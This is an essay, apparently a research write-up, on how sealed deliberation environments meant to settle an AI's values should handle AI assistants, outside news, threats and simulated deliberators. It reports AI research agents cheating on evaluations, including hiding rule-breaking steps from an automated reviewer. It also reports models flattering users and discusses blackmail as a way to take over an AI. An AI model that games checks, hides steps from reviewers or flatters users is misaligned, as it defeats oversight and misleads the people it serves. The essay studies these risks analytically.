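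Someone who builds an assistant before the tests are complete gets much the same advantage as someone who breaks a ban. She has less reason to do it, because she can expect a legal assistant later. The others may also be able to use partly finished tests on hers. The greater danger is that everyone responds to her head start by abandoning the delay, to avoid being left without help in the debate.

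### Narrow tools only

Designers could permit only calculators, proof checkers and search, and nothing that gives advice. This is easier to enforce than a general ban because the environment only has to run the programs on a short list, rather than recognize every forbidden one. In a later discussion of manipulation, one researcher preferred a similar approach, in which people decide beforehand what they want to influence them. The researcher also acknowledged Dai's objection that a list of welcome influences is hard to write because we learn many of our values from other people, through a partly competitive process.

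The tools on such a list differ in how much they could steer somebody. A proof checker returns only "valid" or "invalid", and anyone can write a second checker to confirm the result. A search engine picks ten pages out of perhaps ten million, and if it learns its ranking from what readers like, it can persuade them through the pages it selects. An exact-word search with results sorted by date would be much less useful but much harder to abuse.

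Deliberators would keep the help that is easiest to check but lose help with the kind of judgment they most need, such as deciding how much weight a strange argument deserves. A person who smuggled in a chatbot that wasn't on the list would be as dangerous as under a ban, but a gradual breach seems more likely. Somebody might ask for summaries of the search results, then for the summaries to mention the most important points, then for a recommendation, and none of these requests would look like a decision to admit an assistant.

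### Full freedom

Christiano's designs come closest to leaving AI assistants unrestricted. In the 2012 design, the lone deliberator can run whatever she likes, and in the 2021 design, a person can delegate to a machine instead of a future self. People give up very little under this approach at first, but they may lose the ability to tell whether they reached a conclusion themselves or their assistants led them to it.

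Letting deliberators build or use AI assistants freely requires no enforcement, but those who decline need protection. Christiano and colleagues think the main priority is to keep people who take the cautious approach competitive, so that they don't become irrelevant. The same problem would arise inside a sealed environment. If nine deliberators have assistants and the tenth doesn't, she will probably lose most arguments and may eventually get an assistant just to be heard.

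Since deliberators may build or use any AI, nobody can break this rule, but one careless deliberator can do as much damage as a cheat could under a ban. If she builds a dangerous AI by mistake, it may reach everyone she talks to. The others would at least have assistants of comparable strength to warn them, a defence they would lack under a ban. Christiano wanted the same parity for message filters. This advantage depends on the assistants being different, because copies of the same system will probably overlook the same things.

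### What AI advice does to people's judgment

Some early experiments suggest that people are poor judges of how much an AI adviser affects them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge such a dilemma. People's judgments tended to follow the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without it.

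The version of ChatGPT in the experiment is long obsolete, and a newer assistant might give everybody the same advice, which that version did not. The advice could still be wrong, and in a sealed environment its consistency could even make matters worse, because a thousand deliberators who all lean the same way won't notice that anything has influenced them.

People may also like the advice AI gives. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The 900 American participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study had no independent measure of which advice was correct, so the result concerns which advice people prefer. That preference would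 still matter in a vote on whether to admit an assistant.

The danger in relying on approval is clearest with flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering responses became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

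Choosing assistants by popularity would tend to select flatterers. A flattering assistant would be more likely to keep a deliberator where she started than to lead her to a strange new morality. That is a bad result for an environment meant to improve people's values, and a test for suspicious changes of mind would not detect it.

An AI can also work for the whole group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each person in a small group writes an opinion on a question. The AI drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects one that should have broad support. The members criticize the statement, and the AI revises it. Across studies with more than 5,000 British participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human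 mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before.

An AI mediator could save deliberators from long quarrels, and its statements gave some weight to minority criticisms instead of only repeating the majority's view. But it predicts which of many drafts people will endorse and shows them the winner, which is very close to the method Hackenburg and colleagues used to make a chatbot more persuasive. The mediator has a better purpose and starts from what the members wrote, but it still optimizes for agreement. A group in 1700 might have warmly supported a statement about treating slaves less harshly without questioning slavery itself. An AI mediator seems safer for settling procedures, such as which question to discuss next, than for the final verdict.

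It is also unclear how much AI advice improves people's decisions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025), people in Britain discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75 percent of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with an AI about lighter subjects. A few weeks may be too short for a career decision to improve someone's well-being, but people took the advice before they had much evidence that it was good.

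*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better when people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, perhaps because people couldn't tell when to overrule it. This is a problem for the case for assistants, because deliberators most want one on questions that are beyond them, where they are also least able to judge when to listen to it.

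Removing an assistant may not restore the earlier situation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill within months, deliberators who relied on an assistant for a century would probably be in a much worse position to reject it. This is a further reason to keep some groups unaided throughout a trial.

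Having AI assistants argue against each other looks more promising than trusting one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AIs that had read the story argued for different answers and could support them with checked quotations. People chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. However, the stories contained definite answers, and a moral debate has no such text to check quotations against.

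In their discussion of training data, Christiano and colleagues suggest a more modest role for an AI, as a critic that points out ways a person's confident judgment might be wrong. The person could then withhold judgment. They don't mind if this often leaves people uncertain, as long as enough confident judgments survive. A deliberator could use a critic in the same way. It could still mislead her by criticizing only the views it was biased against, but at least she would have to come up with a positive view herself.

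### AI researchers working on AI safety

If deliberators want a trustworthy assistant, they could use existing AIs to help build it. By 2026, AIs could do part of this work very well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small language models, including deception, invented facts and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

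For each test, the score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the new method had covered:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five tests of the same fault. A geometric mean is zero if any term is zero, so an agent gained nothing from a method that worked on one test but left another unchanged. For all ten faults, the leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit in models up to 4.7 times larger.

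Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. On all seven faults that the human ideas covered, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their scores and the humans could not revise their ideas. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was luck. But starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance once they had a score to raise.

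This means that if deliberators can write several good tests for flattery, AI researchers can probably reduce it. They need several because Chen and colleagues found that improvements didn't carry over when an agent worked on only one test. Somebody also has to decide what counts as flattery in a moral discussion, where the assistant may agree with a deliberator because she is right.

The monitors also found the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score better by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules so that an automated reviewer would approve it. The rate is low, but it includes only detected cheating. If a deliberator used such agents to build an adviser for centuries of moral thought, a single hidden step could matter a great deal.

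*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest AI agents, with no deliberate sabotage, could produce research that looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results can't be reliably checked, so people could become falsely confident that a new system is safe. This argument applies especially to the delay rule, because deliberators who wrongly believed an assistant had passed every test would stop being careful with it.

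AIs may also be weak at deciding which research is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which isn't specific to alignment, tests whether AIs can anticipate the research that human communities later choose to do, and reports a gap between the AIs' proposals and those choices. A proposal could be valuable even if it matches nothing people later published, but different preferences don't seem to explain the whole gap. Experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them judged the AI's unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

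These results favour letting AIs search for ways to pass tests that the deliberators write, and leaving the deliberators to choose between proposals that no test can rank, which include most moral arguments. An AI could overnight raise a score for consistency or for admitting uncertainty, but the deliberators cannot use a score to decide whether Dai's game may be switched off. They also have little reason so far to think that an assistant would choose between two answers better than they would.

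## News of outside events and knowledge of their own situation

An assistant inside the sealed environment knows no more than the deliberators about recent events outside. Only someone outside can supply news, and it keeps arriving long after the designers have chosen the starting library. Designers might also prefer to hide from the deliberators the fact that they are living in a simulation.

### Verdicts that go out of date

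Suppose a panel had gone into isolation in 1975 to work out how poor countries should share smallpox vaccine. The last natural case of the disease occurred in Somalia in October 1977. If the panel had come out in 1985 with a carefully argued scheme, nobody would have needed it, and the panel would have lost eight years it could have spent on malaria.

Deliberators who only rank outcomes may need little news, because judgments about what matters go out of date more slowly than judgments about what to do. In Christiano's 2012 design, they get none. But people also learn which questions to ask by seeing what happens in the world. For example, a philosopher who entered the environment before anyone had built a chatbot might never consider whether one could suffer.

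### Competition as a check on bad reasoning

In 2021, Christiano gave a less obvious reason for contact with the outside. He hopes to separate deliberation from competition by having AIs make money and fight wars for people while they take their time deciding what they want. Ideally, how someone deliberates would not affect how many resources they end up with. The drawback, which he also saw in protected communities that keep making errors, is that competition currently provides an important check on people's sanity.

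He imagines two people, Alice and Charlie. Alice never wants to think about what to do with her resources, and would normally lose them to people who care more about the future. Charlie is careless and, over a long enough deliberation, will inevitably build a dangerous AI or drive himself insane. He would normally lose out gradually to more effective people. Under full protection, both keep their shares.

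Dai wondered whether deliberation had only got as far as it has because of competition. In his view, our standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. He also suggested that people hold beliefs, as they wear clothes, partly to signal something about themselves, so ideas about how to reason may drift at random as fashions do. Competition favours the groups that happen to drift towards something effective. A sealed group would keep drifting without competition to favour its better ideas.

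Christiano and Dai roughly estimated the danger. Christiano guessed that humanity would lose 10 percent of the future's potential value through easy mistakes in deliberation, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent through hard ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce most of the second, so by his figures humanity would lose about five percent of that value by removing competition entirely. Dai expected humanity to lose well over half of the value in total.

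Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and he noted that violence and insecure property are essential to many of the cases where they do backslide. Protection would remove both. Dai replied with examples from his own life, including acquaintances who had become certain of political falsehoods and whom he couldn't persuade otherwise. But these people lived amid plenty of competition, so they are poor evidence that competition keeps people sane.

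News supplies only part of this check, because a deliberator who reads that she was wrong can ignore it, whereas a company that misjudges its customers loses money. Designers could make errors harder to ignore by having deliberators forecast outside events and publishing their scores inside the environment. If a group kept getting its forecasts wrong, the others would have some reason to doubt its moral conclusions too, although skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee good character.

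Christiano suggested that careful deliberators could do something similar without any news, by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and then thinking carefully about whether they still endorse those choices. He also considered milder forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. Sealed groups could compete this way if members could move freely between them, but a group might then attract people by being pleasant rather than by reasoning well.

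### Staged events, selected events and threats

In August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz and broadcast a message in Polish to give Germany a pretext for invading Poland. A sealed deliberator who reads about an event like this in a bulletin cannot interview witnesses, as people outside can, and has to rely on the bulletin alone.

True news can also mislead. Someone who wants deliberators to distrust a minority can forward every true report of a crime by one of its members. The news needn't concern the question under discussion. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Edith Greene and Elizabeth Loftus were running mock trials about eyewitness testimony when the conviction rate suddenly dropped. Many participants mentioned a local news story about a man who had gone free after it emerged that the victim had identified the wrong person. In their second study,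 people who had heard of the case were again less likely to convict. The news may have made these jurors wiser about eyewitnesses, but nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

News also lets outsiders make threats. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a threat is useless if the target can't receive it. Deliberators whose verdict controls the outer AI would be obvious targets for somebody who threatened to torture a million simulated people unless they ruled in his favour. A commenter in *An argument against indirect normativity* thought blackmail could let a remote attacker take over an AI whose designers had not prepared for it, and said that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which blackmailers don't benefit. The commenter considered this a problem for many kinds of AI, whether or not they rely on indirect normativity.

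If everyone knows that no outside information reaches the deliberators, a blackmailer has no reason to send them a threat. The blackmailer can still threaten the outer AI, which has to follow events in order to act. Deliberators with powerful computers might also work out for themselves what threats outsiders would like to make.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who has won

Honest, relevant news can do harm too, if people learn from it who is winning. Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who start negotiating while neither knows who will end up with more power. They talk at the slow pace they find comfortable while the competition between their AIs speeds up, and one of them clearly wins before they have agreed on anything. Both would have liked an early promise to treat each other with respect, but the winner no longer has a selfish reason to make it.

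A small calculation shows how quickly the opportunity disappears. Suppose each of them values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so the first half is worth more than the second. If they fight, the winner takes everything. With even chances, fighting is worth 0.5 to each and an equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both prefer to split. In general, someone whose chance of winning is p will accept any share above p².

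| Alice's chance of winning | Least that Alice accepts | Least that Bob accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Alice stops accepting an equal split once she thinks her chance of winning is above 71 percent, so a rumour can be enough to make her refuse it long before anyone has won.

Christiano suggested that rivals in a hurry could agree only to isolate themselves from the result of the competition until they have reached a better agreement. Alternatively, they could agree that long after the competition ends, the winner will divide the resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to had they never seen the result.

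Christiano's strangest suggestion is that Alice, after winning, simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. If she does this carefully enough, she can't tell whether she is the real winner or a simulation that Bob is running to decide how nice to be to her. She and the simulated Bob can then negotiate as if neither knew who had won. Christiano had no real solution to the problem, though it worried him less than persuasion did.

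The simplest of these agreements gives each side a reason to cheat. If Alice secretly learns that her chance is 95 percent, she can become stubborn. Bob might guess why, but he might also think that stubbornness is part of her character. The winner also has to keep the bargain after the result comes out. A sealed environment helps with this if the designers have built the outer AI to carry out whatever the deliberators agree on, because then Bob doesn't have to trust Alice to keep the bargain.

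### Rawls's veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a more thorough form of agreed ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, generation or even what they think makes a life good. They do know general facts about economics, politics and human psychology, and Rawls puts no limit on this knowledge.

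Christiano's rivals hide much less from themselves. They know what they value, and the only thing they don't know is the result of the competition. This arrangement suits sealed deliberators better, because they would struggle to improve their moral views without knowing what those views were.

Rawls's distinction between general and particular facts still gives a useful rule for news. The deliberators could learn what causes famines, but not which side is winning this year's war. But some general facts would also reveal the result. If researchers outside discover that societies with strict religious laws always outcompete the rest, deliberators who learn this will know which side it favours.

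Rawls also lifts the veil in stages. Once people have chosen the principles, delegates who write a constitution learn the general facts about their own society. Legislators learn more, and the judges and officials who apply the laws to particular cases know all the facts. Designers could release news on a similar schedule, so that deliberators hear about particular events only after settling the principles that apply to those events. They might choose a bad principle because they hadn't seen a case that exposes its fault, so they should be allowed to reopen a principle if they record their reasons.

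Some evidence suggests that people agree more easily when they don't know their own situation. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups of students choose a rule for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would get. The groups reached agreement with little difficulty. Most chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, rather than follow Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. The stakes were only a few dollars, and people deciding how to divide up the future might find it harder to agree.

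### Rulings on facts the panel doesn't have

Deliberators can sometimes give up-to-date instructions without hearing any news. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a weather forecaster whose judgment you trust completely. She thinks the chance of rain is 5 percent, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. It would be a mistake to ignore her and a mistake to adopt her 5 percent. You should believe roughly what she would believe if she knew about the clouds. If P stands for your probabilities, P′ for hers, and X for the information that you have and she lacks, then:

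P(rain | she has P′) = P′(rain | X)

Sealed deliberators may be excellent judges of what matters but know nothing about recent events. They can leave conditional verdicts, which are conclusions of the form "if the world is like this, do that", so that people outside can supply the missing facts themselves.

Suppose, for example, that people want to build factories in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. A probe is on its way, and the panel expects it to make one of three discoveries. The panel scores each policy under each discovery:

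| | Nothing alive (70%) | Microbes (20%) | Animals that feel pain (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everywhere | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| Build in one small region | 6 | 5 | −50 |
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the panel has to choose one policy for all three cases, its best choice is to build in one small region, which has an average score of 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.2. If it rules separately on each discovery, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8. Good's theorem describes this gain from free evidence, except that here somebody else looks at the evidence. Ten years later the probe finds microbes, and the people outside build in one small region. The panel may be working on another question by then, and it doesn't need to learn what the probe found on Europa.

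Suppose the probe finds animals frozen in the ice that might revive if warmed. Strictly speaking, nothing there is alive, so the first ruling applies and the builders destroy them. The panel would have been horrified, but it hadn't thought of this case. It can't avoid the problem by listing more cases, since 20 independent yes-or-no facts already produce more than a million combinations.

The panel could help by issuing a catch-all ruling, such as "if you find anything we haven't described, do nothing irreversible and ask us". Someone would still have to notice that the discovery is new, and the builders would prefer not to notice. The panel could also explain its reasons, so that people outside could see that the rule about microbes was about suffering.

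The outer AI could instead use Elga's formula and predict what the panel would have said about frozen animals, but that prediction would be harder to check than a written ruling. If the deliberators are emulations, the designers could restart a saved copy of the panel, tell it about the discovery and collect its ruling, while the original panel continued undisturbed. The copied deliberators would be people too, and the designers would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.

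Elga's X also has to include everything relevant that outsiders know. If they can choose which facts to include, they can look for a selection that produces the ruling they want, as the prosecutor did with his tests. A panel that only supposes a fact may also judge differently from one that knows it is true. Denny would give up his piano if he vividly imagined the lives he could save, but he might write a stingy ruling about a famine that he considered only as a possibility.

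A calendar is probably the safest news to let in. In Elga's example, somebody without a watch is waiting for a train. She thinks there is an even chance that it will come, and she knows that if it does, it will arrive after exactly an hour. After 55 minutes, she isn't sure whether the hour is up, so her confidence has fallen to 40 percent. She could have predicted this fall, but it gives her no reason to be less confident at the start. She should be guided instead by what she would think if she knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed. Deliberators who have lost track of the years might likewise give up on a promise that still has ten years to run, so outsiders should ask what they would think given the correct date.

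Complete trust of this kind is rare, and Elga thinks it is reasonable only in highly idealized circumstances. If your forecaster announces that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that she has gone crazy. Designers could similarly tell the outer AI to send extraordinary rulings back for review. But in 1700, a ruling that nobody may own slaves might have seemed just as absurd to many people.

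### Delayed digests and answers on request

Deliberators can't learn from conditional verdicts which questions have become urgent, so designers may still want to send in some news. They could send a digest of events every ten years. The delay gives people outside time to expose staged events. If people outside expose half of the remaining hoaxes every two years, only one in 32 will survive until the digest. An attacker would also have to wait a decade to find out whether a story had worked.

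Delaying the news does not prevent biased selection, however, because a one-sided digest can consist entirely of true stories. Designers could have several rival editors each write a digest, as the Texas electricity polls had rival interests check the briefing. Delay also doesn't help in an emergency, and it doesn't weaken a threat whose deadline falls after the next digest.

The other way is to answer the deliberators' questions and send nothing else. An attacker then can't choose the topic, and a short factual answer gives him little room to persuade. But deliberators can only ask about things they have thought of. The 1975 panel, for example, might have asked every year how much vaccine the factories were making and never asked whether smallpox still existed.

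Requests also reveal what the deliberators are thinking about. If a group asks what it would cost to close every slaughterhouse, whoever reads the question can guess where the debate is heading and start preparing evidence. The deliberators could hide their interests by agreeing on a long list of standing questions that outsiders answer every year. A standing question about which of the group's problems no longer exist would also have told the smallpox panel that its problem was gone.

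### What happens when jurors hear the news

Courts have long tried to control what jurors hear. In 1999, Nancy Steblay and three colleagues combined 44 tests of the effects of pretrial publicity, with 5,755 participants. The Jury Expert (2014), reviewing this research, notes that people who had seen negative coverage of a defendant were more likely to find him guilty than those who had seen less or none. The average correlation was about 0.16. If half of all participants voted guilty, a correlation of that size would mean that about 58 percent of those who had seen the negative coverage voted guilty, compared with 42 percent of the others.

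Pretrial publicity can make jurors more lenient as well as harsher. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combined 98 effects and found that coverage favourable to the defendant made people less likely to think he was guilty. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime and other factors.

Evidence from real trials is more reassuring. Cal State Fullerton's *Pretrial Publicity Effect Is Limited* describes work by Jon Bruschke, a leading proponent of the view that the effect is weak. He studied all federal murder trials over three years and found that conviction rates were the same in cases with heavy publicity and cases with none, and highest in cases with a little. Bruschke thinks experiments exaggerate the effect, partly because participants have only weeks to forget what they read. But in the 1999 analysis, studies with a longer gap between the publicity and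 the judgment found larger effects. Heavily publicized cases may also differ in other ways, such as better lawyers or more careful jury selection.

A 1990 experiment by Geoffrey Kramer, Norbert Kerr and John Carroll may help explain the disagreement. With a delay between the publicity and the trial, factual publicity led to fewer guilty votes from mock jurors, but emotional publicity remained just as damaging. A delayed digest should therefore probably leave out the photographs, though without them deliberators in comfortable surroundings may underestimate the suffering the digest describes.

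News that reaches only a few members can still influence the rest of the group. *Bias in the eye of the beholder* reports on an experiment with 495 mock jurors on 96 juries, some of which mixed people who had read different articles. Jurors who had read no coverage picked up a bias from colleagues who had read articles that weakened the prosecution's case. Articles against the defendant had less lasting influence, and after deliberation, the verdicts of jurors who had read them didn't differ significantly from those of jurors who had read nothing.

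The University of South Florida reports that, in its researchers' experiment, juries made up entirely of people who had read articles against the prosecution always acquitted. Juries of people who had read only articles against the defendant convicted 38 percent of the time. The university concludes that publicity is more likely to produce acquittals than convictions, but that comparison can't be made without the conviction rate of juries that had read neither kind of article.

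Jurors can also forget where they learned something. In a 2007 experiment, Christine Ruva and colleagues found that after deliberating, mock jurors who had read news coverage were more likely to misremember it as trial evidence. Jurors who worked alone didn't make this mistake. Deliberators who talk for decades would need a written record of which bulletin each claim came from.

### Telling people to forget it

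If harmful news gets in, telling people to ignore it may not remove its influence. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence pushed verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the judge's instruction to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling. They also give extra weight to evidence that lawyers contest and the judge then allows, so arguing publicly over whether to admit a news item could increase its influence.

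Telling jurors to disregard information can increase its effect on their decision. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago had mock jurors decide how much an injured person should receive. Jurors awarded an average of $33,000 when they thought the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 when they heard that he was insured. When the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000.

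Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe two popular explanations for why jurors may fail to do so. The first is that trying not to think about something takes effort, and a juror who is already struggling to follow a trial may become more sensitive to it. The second is that people resent losing the freedom to decide for themselves, so they pay more attention to whatever the judge forbids.

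Sandberg and colleagues tested four ways to help jurors disregard evidence in a hypothetical murder trial. They gave jurors a reason to suspect the motives of whoever had introduced the evidence, or a substantive reason to ignore it, such as unreliability, instead of a legal technicality. They also had jurors promise to disregard it or advise future jurors on how to do so. The first experiment tested every combination, and the remedies worked best together. In the second, jurors who received all four plus the judge's instruction convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. A lower rate isn't always better, though, because an ideal remedy would only bring the rate back to that of people who had never heard the evidence.

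Some legal scholars think pessimism about instructions to disregard information is exaggerated, and that these instructions work imperfectly, better in some circumstances than in others. In two experiments published in 2009, mock jurors managed to ignore forbidden evidence if it was ordinary, but not if it was unusual. This gives designers of a sealed environment little reason to rely on such instructions, because the news they most want people to forget will rarely be ordinary.

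If outside news reaches a group of emulated deliberators, the designers could restore the whole group from a copy saved before the news arrived, a remedy no court has. This would completely remove the effect of the news on the group, but it would also erase everything the group had thought since the copy was saved. Designers who could do this at will could keep restarting the deliberation until it reached a verdict they approved of. The power to restore the group should therefore lie with somebody who doesn't know which way the debate is going, and every use of it should be permanently recorded.

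### Locking people in

Courts can also sequester jurors, which means housing them together, usually in a hotel, and controlling their contact with other people and the news. It is hard to measure whether this improves verdicts, because judges reserve it for unusual trials. Sequestration also can't undo what jurors read before the trial.

The drawbacks of isolation are easier to see. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent 265 days in sequestration in 1995, and the judge dismissed ten jurors during that time. When he removed three of the deputies who guarded the jury, most of the remaining jurors refused to come to court until he had spoken to them. They reached a verdict in under four hours, and critics have wondered whether they mainly wanted to go home. In 2001, New York dropped its requirement to sequester jurors during deliberations in serious criminal cases.

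The Catholic Church has long experience of isolating people. In May 2025, 133 cardinals met in Rome to elect a successor to Pope Francis. They gave up their phones, and the Vatican switched off the mobile signal on its territory. Church law forbids cardinals in a conclave to read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. About a hundred cooks, drivers, doctors and other staff took an oath of secrecy and faced automatic excommunication if they broke it. The cardinals elected Leo XIV on the second day.

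This is good evidence that determined people can keep news out for two days. But the cardinals had spent the two weeks before the conclave in meetings about the state of the Church, with the world's newspapers available to them. Their method resembles Rawls's stages in reverse, since they learned the particular facts first and then cut themselves off from news to decide.

The rules also let a cardinal communicate with the outside for grave and urgent reasons if a small committee agrees. The committee consists of the official who runs the Church between popes and three cardinals chosen by lot, who are replaced every three days. A sealed environment could copy this arrangement. An attacker who wanted to send in a false report of an emergency couldn't know long beforehand whom to corrupt, and nobody would hold the power long enough to get used to it.

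Isolation can also pressure people to finish. During the papal election of 1268 to 1271 in Viterbo, after the cardinals had failed for many months to choose a pope, local people locked them in, cut their food and reportedly took the roof off the building. The new pope, Gregory X, then made isolation and shrinking meals part of Church law for papal elections. Deliberators who miss the outside world will feel some of the same pressure even if nobody intends it, and a group that has agreed to stay until it reaches a verdict may settle for the first one that comes up.

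### What deliberators may know about themselves

Many emulated deliberators will work out why they can't go home. Christiano remarked in 2012 that anyone who found herself with an apparently infinite computer would soon realize that her situation was hypothetical. He expected this realization to change his own views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations. It could also encourage the selfishness that Dai worried about. Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in these discussions, pointed out that an idealized person might conclude without being told that she was probably in a simulation, and that this might change her behavior.

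It is unclear how much a discovery like this would change ordinary conduct. The closest experiments may be those that try to weaken people's belief in free will, often with a text arguing that it is an illusion. An influential 2008 study found that such a text made people cheat more. In 2022, Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments and found that these methods weaken the belief, but found little sign that this affects how people behave afterwards. The comparison is limited because an emulation, unlike the reader of such a text, doesn't have the same body, job and family as before.

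Christiano wanted the 2021 design to avoid this problem. Ideally, the chain of delegates would contain only people who are indistinguishable from people who will really exist. No one in it should see her world, think that her AI would never bring it about, and conclude that she is one of the imaginary people who decide the AI's goal. For the same reason, the AI would ask each person only about her own future, much as if she were giving it ordinary instructions.

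Dai objected that the last delegate in the chain will be busy with her own life, while the AI needs an opinion about what to do today. The obvious way to get one is to copy her into a virtual environment, explain the situation and ask, but the copy would then know that she wasn't in the real world, and the same problem would return.

Christiano answered that nobody has to explain anything. The AI predicts what these future people would want and whether it could provide it. If it would have gathered too few resources to do so, it counts this against the plan that led there and considers another. The people only say what they want, and they never learn that the AI has abandoned the future they live in because it would fail them.

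He then conceded that he didn't think the strong form of this could work. As people grow wiser, they may realize that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will choose a different past and they will never exist, so they may prefer to keep quiet. More generally, people may look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason.

Suppose the AI gathers plenty of resources in one future and squanders them in another. A neutral judge might give these futures 8 and 3 out of 10. If the residents of each give their own world 9, the AI scores 9 either way and has no reason to gather anything. Christiano doubted that anyone could restore this incentive without giving up the separation between a world's judges and its residents, which is meant to discourage manipulation. He thought many other proposals had a worse form of the same problem, and that others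 seemed to avoid it only because they were vague about what "values" meant.

Designers of a virtual environment could try to hide from the deliberators that it is virtual. They would need to ration computing power, keep the physics convincing and remove each person's memory of the brain scan. The deception would then have to last for centuries among curious people whose whole job is to think. If it failed, the deliberators would have good reason to doubt everything else the designers had told them, including the contents of the library.

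Hiding the simulation from the deliberators also looks wrong by the standards the environment exists to protect. Designers who hide it to keep the verdict from changing are manipulating the deliberators, unless the deliberators would approve if they understood. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. The equivalent for a deliberator would be withdrawing her part of the verdict, but that wouldn't help her once the outer AI has acted on it.

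Consent would remove much of the objection to keeping emulations ignorant of their own situation. People could agree to this before being scanned, although an emulation who had forgotten agreeing might not feel bound. It would be a bad sign if few people volunteered on those terms.

A more honest approach is to tell the deliberators that they are simulated and ask what they would want for the world if they were living in it today as ordinary people. Elga's train case suggests this conditional form. The deliberators can answer the question knowing that they are simulated, but they have to set that knowledge aside, and jurors do this badly even when the fact concerns a stranger's insurance. Designers could at least ask people the same questions before the scan, and look closely at any answer that moved in the emulations' favour soon after they learned they were simulated.
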